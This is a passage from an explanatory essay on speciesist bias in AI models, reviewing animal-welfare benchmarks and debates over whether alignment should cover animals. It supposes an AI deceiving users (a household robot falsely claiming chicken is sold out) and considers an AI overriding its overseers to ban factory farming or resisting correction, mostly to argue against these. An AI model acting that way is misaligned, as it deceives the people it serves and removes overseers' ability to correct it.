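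Finally, Arandjelović objected that using animals for wool or meat need not involve suffering, because shearing can be painless and a dead animal feels nothing. He thought Singer and Tse's objection rested on a leftover religious belief that all life has value, which is an odd charge against Singer, who has argued for decades against the sanctity of human life. Singer and Tse grant that people could keep sheep for wool without harming them, but they say the industry cuts flesh from around sheep's anuses, often without pain relief, shears sheep roughly, and ships many alive to the Middle East for slaughter. They add that animals in the meat industry feel pain, stress and fear before they die. This answers Arandjelović's objection as it applies to actual farming. He is still right that using an animal is not inherently cruel, so the word "wool" in a model's answer is not by itself a sign of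 bias.

### Accuracy or bias

Singer and Tse's essay in Nautilus complained that an AI tool for lawyers might treat animals as property rather than as sentient beings with interests of their own. Wesley J. Smith, who chairs the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, replied in Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI “Speciesism”* that the law does treat animals as property, so a model that says so is accurate. He argued that a model that promoted Singer's views would be "a propaganda machine", untrustworthy and biased against humans. He expected that chatbots would already describe the case for animal rights to anyone who asked, and he suggested that Singer develop his own model if he wanted one that rejects speciesism.

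Smith is largely right about the law, but an accurate answer would mention more than ownership. Kaņepājs and Li (2025) point out in *Road to AnimalHarmBench* that one of the European Union's basic treaties calls animals sentient beings and requires governments to pay full regard to their welfare when making policy on technology.

Common morality is a harder case. A model would be mistaken to deny the factual statement "Most people think it is acceptable to kill pigs for food", but the popularity of that view does not make the moral judgement "Killing a pig is okay" true. Smith does not want models to confine themselves to factual statements either. He thinks they may tell users that a rat is not the equal of a boy, which he calls a truth.

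Hagendorff and colleagues agree with Smith that models reflect what most people think and do. They wrote in 2022 that speciesist bias in AI differs from racist or sexist bias because it accurately captures majority views. They still call it bias because they think models should represent "the world as it should be". For images, however, they want models to show the world as it is, with hens in sheds, because idyllic pictures hide the injustice. In both cases they judge models by what would help animals, so when they call a model biased they are already making a moral judgement.

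The central dispute is whether a model that matches prevailing attitudes to animals is biased or accurate, which depends on whether those attitudes are unjust. Tests of models cannot settle that question, but they can show whether models do match human attitudes and whether their answers are consistent with the principles they state.

### Later tests

*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024), by Ghose, Tse and colleagues including Singer, describes an early system for scoring AI models' answers about animals. Each answer received one score from 0 to 100 for truthfulness about how people treat an animal and another for consideration of the animal's own perspective. The study combined 24 questions with 17 animals and 8 points of view, such as utilitarianism and public opinion, to obtain 3,264 answers each from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Asked whether it is okay to experiment on dogs, GPT-4 answered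 that the issue is complex and opinions vary, which earned 85 for truthfulness and 50 for consideration. GPT-4 also did the scoring, so a score for shrimps reflects one model's guess about a shrimp's point of view. The paper presents the results as a trial of the method.

AnimalHarmBench (2025) measured whether an answer makes harm to animals more likely. Kaņepājs and Li, who helped develop it, considered measuring speciesism but doubted that companies or the public would want to minimise it. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, the test has 4,350 questions, of which 1,850 come from Reddit and the rest combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Answers about elephants and dolphins were more protective than answers about rodents, shrimps and sardines. Wording also mattered a great deal. Asking "Is it okay to experiment on" an animal produced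 more harmful answers than asking "Is it problematic to experiment on" the same animal, so it is risky to rely on any single prompt.

A reader commenting on Kaņepājs and Li's article noted that scores from the three AI models judging the answers agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. The same reader was uneasy about penalising models for reflecting majority moral views. Kaņepājs replied that actions most people accept, such as eating meat, can still harm animals, and that a test should register this. His reply is reasonable, because one can estimate harm without deciding whether it is justified. But a poor score is then evidence only of harm and does not support calling a model unfair.

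Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested unfairness directly with SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 first-person remarks, such as one praising a soft new pigskin jacket. On average, 17 models labelled 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. The researchers conclude that models recognise speciesism but seldom condemn it. The 86% figure is weak evidence of recognition, because every remark was speciesist by design and a model that always answered "speciesist" would have scored 100%. Whether 34% is too low depends on the crux. Rates of condemnation followed Western custom, ranging from 49% for fur to 28% for meat.

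The comparisons with people are more informative. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models tests that psychologists had used on people. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models ranged from 1.8 to 3.3. Yet when only one of two sinking boats could be saved, the models nearly always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, even as many as 100, and favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did. In a third test, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. When the question described them as equally capable mentally, people favoured the human, while the models had no preference. When it described the chimpanzee as more capable, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee.

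So these models did not simply copy prevailing attitudes. Their answers were closer to the view Kagan attributed to most people, that persons of any species count for more than other beings. But the questions drew attention to mental capacity, and these tests were probably in the models' training data.

The models still treated dogs and pigs differently. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal, the models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. This is the best evidence of bias that does not assume Singer's conclusion. If mental capacity is what matters, as the models' answers about the chimpanzee imply, there is little reason to treat a pig so differently from a dog.

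Singer and Tse reported much smaller tests of their own in Nautilus. In October 2023 they asked chatbots about the ethics of a farmer who poisons his neighbour's farm. For chickens, pigs, fish and most other animals, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually discussed the harm to the neighbour but not to the animals. In November 2025 ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish. The wording had changed slightly, from a "meat farmer" to a "fish farmer", and they quote only one new answer, but that answer at least shows that a newer model could raise the issue unprompted.

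They also asked GPT-5.1 for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. It included animal welfare or cruelty in 6 of 10 runs, though never in the top three. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. Singer and Tse take the result as a sign of gradual improvement, but they give no earlier figure to compare it with. Smith is unsure that animal welfare belongs in the top ten.

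Models gave recipes as readily as before for any meat except cat and dog, a distinction Singer and Tse call clearly speciesist. It may be partly due to United States law, which banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food in 2018, but that would not show that the distinction is fair.

The 2026 tests look more closely at what models do when they aren't asked directly about ethics. ANIMA, which Sentient Futures launched as AnimalHarmBench 2.0, is a partial exception. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes its original version as 26 questions, some only implicitly about welfare, with answers marked by an AI judge on up to 13 criteria. Nobody had yet compared the judge's marks with those of human experts. General training in following instructions, without special material on animals, raised a small model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the test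 partly measures skill at answering questions.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, used 1,088 five-turn conversations to measure how well models keep to their position on animal welfare when a user argues against it. The user first mentions an everyday matter, such as buying a collar that sprays a dog when it barks, then asks about animal welfare, and then disputes the model's answer three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.31. The average score was 0.60 for companion animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates.

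Much of that gap may come from differences between the conversations rather than the species. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal in a text, the difference was only 0.027. This is the right way to test for speciesism, but it probably understates the effect because they swapped only animals that fit the same situation, such as a rabbit for a fox in a question about fur. Agreement among the human reviewers about the scores was also low.

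*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animals. A model choosing at random would have picked a harmless option 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time and the rest did so far less often, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%. But the researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A customer in Seville who asks for an authentic cultural spectacle may well want the bullfight, and without knowing what human travel agents would book, it is unclear how much of the result is bias and how much is good service. When the instructions described a company that cares about animals, the rate of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

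The results varied widely between outings. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Scores tended to be higher when a larger share of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. The sample is small, but the correlation fits Singer and Tse's original claim that models learn their attitudes to animals from what people have written.

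What a model says about animals does not reliably predict what it will do. GPT-5.5 ranked second of seven models in Luong and colleagues' conversations but tied for last of ten when booking outings. The behaviour of newer models is also hard to predict. On SpeciesismBench, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the remarks, and GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 in the booking test.

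## Human values alone or the interests of all sentient beings

Developers who want to change how a model treats animals must decide whose values it should follow. This is a question of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the intended goals or values. Singer and Tse wrote little directly about alignment in their 2022 paper, as Tse acknowledged when he posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He explained that they had kept to topics familiar in AI ethics, partly to suit the project's funders. But the paper's last section, on whether AI systems can make ethically sound decisions, is closely related to alignment.

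### Building ethics into machines

Singer and Tse use Allen, Smit and Wallach's distinction between two ways of giving machines ethics. A top-down approach gives the machine moral principles to apply, while a bottom-up approach rewards it for behaving in ways that people find appropriate. Singer and Tse think both would pass on prevailing attitudes toward animals to the machine.

In a top-down approach, designers have to decide which beings have moral status, how to weigh different kinds of consequences, and whether obeying the law is enough. Designers in a commercial field will probably give mainstream answers, which ignore or discount animals' interests. Older moral theories may not help, since Aquinas and Kant both denied that people have duties to animals.

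A bottom-up system learns from human approval, so it learns to overlook what its human raters overlook. People who think animals are irrelevant to AI will not look for harm to them, and so will not rate it. Animals cannot supply the missing ratings. A person can switch off a machine that is doing something wrong, and the machine can learn from this what people want, but a hen doesn't know that the machine can be switched off. Singer and Tse suggest that AI could partly make up for this by learning to interpret animals' sounds, facial expressions, movements and heart rates. They want independent experts, not farm owners, to make the final assessment of the animals' welfare.

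Singer and Tse also criticise a 2018 proposal by Wu and Lin for building ethics into learning systems. Wu and Lin assumed that under normal circumstances "the majority of humans do behave ethically", but most people buy factory-farmed products if they can afford them. If factory farming is wrong, a machine that copies the majority will also act wrongly.

This argument shows that neither method protects animals by itself. It does not show that AI must end up with the average person's attitudes, and the models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested in 2025 scored as less speciesist than Americans on a questionnaire. Companies now combine the two methods by writing principles for their models and training them on ratings. Singer and Tse dismiss such hybrids, arguing that they inherit the problems of both methods. That seems too quick, because a written principle can direct raters to a harm they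 would otherwise miss.

### Extinction and the LessWrong exchange

A critic on LessWrong thought the paper had missed the most serious risk, that a misaligned AI might kill all the animals. The critic also thought it uncontroversial that alignment should include animals, and expected most people working on alignment to want a good future to represent the interests of every being with moral status, even aliens.

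Tse answered that an AI aligned only with humans is not really aligned. He also doubted that extinction would be the worst outcome for animals. He thought most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so extinction could be good for them. A misaligned AI, in his view, might create more suffering than extinction would remove. He added that such claims probably do not belong in a paper introducing a new field.

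They were partly comparing extinction with different things. The critic allowed that extinction might be better for animals than the present, because of factory farming, but thought it much worse than a future in which an aligned AI looked after their interests. The critic also thought futures with vast suffering were unlikely.

Tse's view of animals' lives is disputed. It depends heavily on how one counts the enormous numbers of young fish, insects and other small animals that die soon after hatching, and on whether they are sentient. The view also creates a difficulty for his wider position, because if an AI aligned with all sentient beings might exterminate wild animals for their own good, agreeing to include animals leaves much unsettled. Another commenter imagined the opposite mistake, in which an AI decides that animals live well now and creates many more such lives.

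### Basic alignment with animal welfare

Tse returned to the subject with Singer, the philosopher Adrià Moret and Soenke Ziesche, who had written about aligning AI with animals' interests in 2021. In *AI Alignment*, Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025) argue that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice. They conclude that there are strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. They maintain that existing methods could achieve much less for animals without this concern, since most alignment proposals aim at human intentions, preferences or values. They also recommend policies for AI companies and governments.

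The premise resembles one in Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief, where he argued that people should prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker version, in which people have to act only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The 2025 premise is close to the weaker version. It doesn't require equal consideration, so people who give animals' interests much less weight than human interests can accept it.

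*Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (Animal Ethics, 2026) draws on the 2025 paper to explain what basic alignment would mean in practice. A self-driving car would change its route to spare animals if this required minimal sacrifice. A system managing production would not increase suffering if a cheap alternative existed. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, places this standard between a stronger one, which would accept significant sacrifices to protect animals, and a weaker one, which concerns only how models talk about them. Companies could apply any of the three with tools they already use, such as written principles and guidelines for the people who rate answers. The organisation also wants independent audits, and tests that try to provoke advice harmful to animals.

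The effect of basic alignment depends largely on what counts as a significant cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a change would spare each chicken in a shed of 30,000 some pain for 5 cents a bird. The cost per bird is trivial, but the total is $1,500, which a farmer with thin margins might call significant. Basic alignment works well for a car that can easily take another road, but it may do little about factory farming, where most of the harm occurs and many improvements cost money.

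Coghlan and Parker objected in a 2026 commentary that basic alignment is sometimes not enough. Tse and colleagues replied, in a response summarised on PhilPeople, that they chose the "basic" standard for language models for pragmatic reasons and did not mean it as a limit in principle. They agree that the degree of alignment should depend on how the AI is used.

This answers the objection but makes the proposal less appealing. A company can agree to avoid harms when doing so is cheap without deciding how much animals matter, but it would have to decide that to determine how much profit a farm system should give up for its chickens.

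### How far AI may steer people

In Nautilus, Singer and Tse discuss a household robot that buys and cooks food for a family who are not vegan. They don't think it should serve only vegan meals, because that would interfere with the family's autonomy and wouldn't help animals, since customers would stop buying such robots. But they think it would be ethically problematic for the robot to uncritically accept the family's wish for as much factory-farmed food as they like. They say AI should try to "tilt the balance to some degree".

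Singer and Tse do not say how far a robot should go in steering a family away from meat. It could suggest a bean stew before a chicken one, mention how the chicken lived, or falsely say the shop had run out of chicken. The first two leave the family free to choose, while the third deceives them, even if all three reduce their meat consumption equally. Of Singer and Tse's two reasons for restraint, only autonomy rules out the lie, because the commercial reason would not apply if the family never found out or if every robot on the market did the same.

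Singer and Tse think the stakes are higher when AI plans meals for a school or company, or helps set policy for state hospitals, because far more animals are involved. But these decisions also affect more people, many of whom never chose the AI and cannot switch it off. So the larger the institution, the more reason AI has to make its case openly to the officials responsible and let them decide.

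### The case for putting human values first

People who want alignment to focus on humans may still think animals matter. Researchers do not yet know how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue any chosen goal, and an AI that cannot reliably follow human values cannot reliably protect animals either. Most technical work on alignment would therefore be useful whichever values people eventually choose.

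A LessWrong essay, *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* (2026), develops this view for readers convinced that AI will soon transform the world. It favours alignment work that takes few positions on values, because people with different moral views can cooperate on it and humanity can settle the hard questions later, when it is wiser. The essay also claims that a future with flourishing humans, no animal suffering and almost none of today's animals would be at least 90% as good as one in which those animals flourished too. On that view, risks to humans deserve most of the attention. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligent machine could reason the same way about a future full of flourishing machines and almost no humans.

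The essay nevertheless warns against training models to be indifferent to animals. Customers may complain about being lectured on meat, and companies may respond by teaching models that eating it is fine because everyone does. Training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. When researchers trained a model on 90 individually harmless statements that matched Hitler's biography, it began to act like Hitler. Similarly, a model taught to defer to custom about meat might start following popular opinion on everything. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and the essay suggests experiments to find out.

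Human values may also protect animals once people think them through. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Many people already dislike what happens on factory farms and prefer not to think about it. Singer and Tse's account of moral progress gives this hope some support. They quote the historian W.E.H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that concern for others spreads from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals. If reflection helped to extend that concern in the past, an AI that helps people reflect could extend it further.

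Moret, in a 2023 paper listed on PhilPeople, proposed a version of Yudkowsky's procedure that takes sentient nonhumans into account from the start. A defender of the original can reply that this is unnecessary if people would include animals after careful reflection, and overrules humanity's considered judgement if they would not. But choosing whose volition to extrapolate is itself a moral choice. Few people would think it a good reason to leave women out of such a procedure that the men it consulted might well protect them.

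Careful reflection does not guarantee agreement, either. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky himself is highly confident that animals have no moral status, because he doubts that they are conscious.

AI companies are not trying to carry out his procedure, as Dickens (2026) observes in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He estimates that a deep solution to alignment would have an 80% chance of being good for animals, but that today's methods, if they worked, would have only a 50% chance. He gives a 30% probability to futures with enough time for the deep solution and 15% to futures in which today's methods suffice. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ 0.45, or 70%. The numbers are guesses, but the average is above 50% only because it includes futures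 with a deep solution. If companies continue with roughly their current methods and those methods work, his estimate is 50%.

Dickens also doubts that anyone should want an AI that would override the people in charge of it to ban factory farming. An AI that takes drastic action based on its own view of ethics could cause a catastrophe if that view were even slightly wrong. This objection applies even if Singer is right about animals, because developers cannot yet be sure that a system has learned the values they meant to teach it.

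The alternative is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and change its goals. In Tremlett (2026), *AGI & Animals Symposium*, an online discussion, the organiser Toby Tremlett preferred this because he thinks current values are probably wrong and wants time to improve them. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering worried that whoever controlled such an AI might never allow that improvement. He had the impression that people at Anthropic are much more sympathetic to animals than the public is, and suggested that animals might do better if Anthropic built its values into the first AI with broadly human-level abilities.

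Many people would be alarmed that the staff of one company were settling a moral question for everyone, in a way that most people had not accepted. It would also set a precedent for other groups to demand that companies build in their values, including the meat industry, which has far more money than animal advocates. Basic alignment is less open to these objections than the stronger kinds, because it requires little and can leave the final decision with the user.

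### Would AI that is good for people be good for animals?

In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI [artificial general intelligence] goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* shows the final vote as a chart. In the discussion thread, Tremlett (2026), *AGI & Animals*, one participant, Steven Rouk, saw a slight majority for disagreement, a cluster of votes at slight agreement, and few for strong agreement.

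Voters who disagreed did not necessarily expect harm. Dickens noted that the poll defined "probably" as a 70% chance, so someone who thought a good outcome 60% likely should have disagreed. Jim Buhler voted 0% because he thought nobody could justify a belief either way. The poll was also voluntary and ran on a forum where animal welfare is a common cause, so the result is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

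Many pessimists pointed out that technology has made people much richer while factory farming has made life far worse for animals. Erich Grunewald thought this pattern could reverse, because meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier and its substitutes have a lot. According to the symposium's summary, Hannah McKay argued that cultivated meat also faces regulatory, political and consumer barriers, and is unlikely to get past them all. If there were four independent barriers, for example, and a 70% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing all four would be only 24%. But the barriers may not be independent, since cultivated meat that was much cheaper and better would also weaken political and consumer resistance.

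Several participants thought wild animals mattered more, because there are so many of them. AI might make it possible to reduce their suffering, or it might help people take ecosystems full of suffering animals to other planets. According to *Best of*, the forum's selection of posts, Simon Eckerström Liedholm put the chance of a good outcome for wild animals at 30%.

Peter Wildeford separated two questions that the statement conflates. The first is whether a world in which humans do well would also be good for animals, perhaps because a rich society would abandon factory farming. The second is whether the things that make AI good for humans would also make it good for animals. Wildeford was more worried about the second, since AI might learn the human values of about 2025 and keep them. The second question is the one that matters for alignment, because cheap substitutes could end factory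 farming even if AI cared nothing for animals, but its values would then give animals no protection if another profitable way of using them emerged.

The usual case for alignment is that researchers cannot trust a more capable AI to treat humans well automatically. Elif Özdemir argued that it would therefore be inconsistent to assume that it will treat animals well. The comparison is fair, but an AI that follows human values starts with at least some concern for animals, whereas an AI with arbitrary goals might have none for humans.

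### What developers have tried

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, and uses in training them, lists the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the many values that Claude should weigh. Animal Ethics takes this as evidence that including animals is technically feasible. The list is not ranked, and Dickens thinks its practical effect is unclear. He guesses that an AI trained on such a document would not ban factory farming against its users' wishes. This approach is much closer to basic alignment than to the AI that critics fear, because Claude is also meant to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other values when they conflict. Concern for animals therefore does not permit it to resist control.

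A line in a constitution may not change a model's behaviour much, since Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than chance when tested on booking outings.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried a more direct method. They trained a small model on about 3,000 synthetic documents meant to encourage compassion for animals, and it scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for training on example instructions and answers. The test is short and their own team wrote it, so the 77% may overstate how far the compassion extended. The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, which is a serious practical problem because companies usually train models much further before releasing them.
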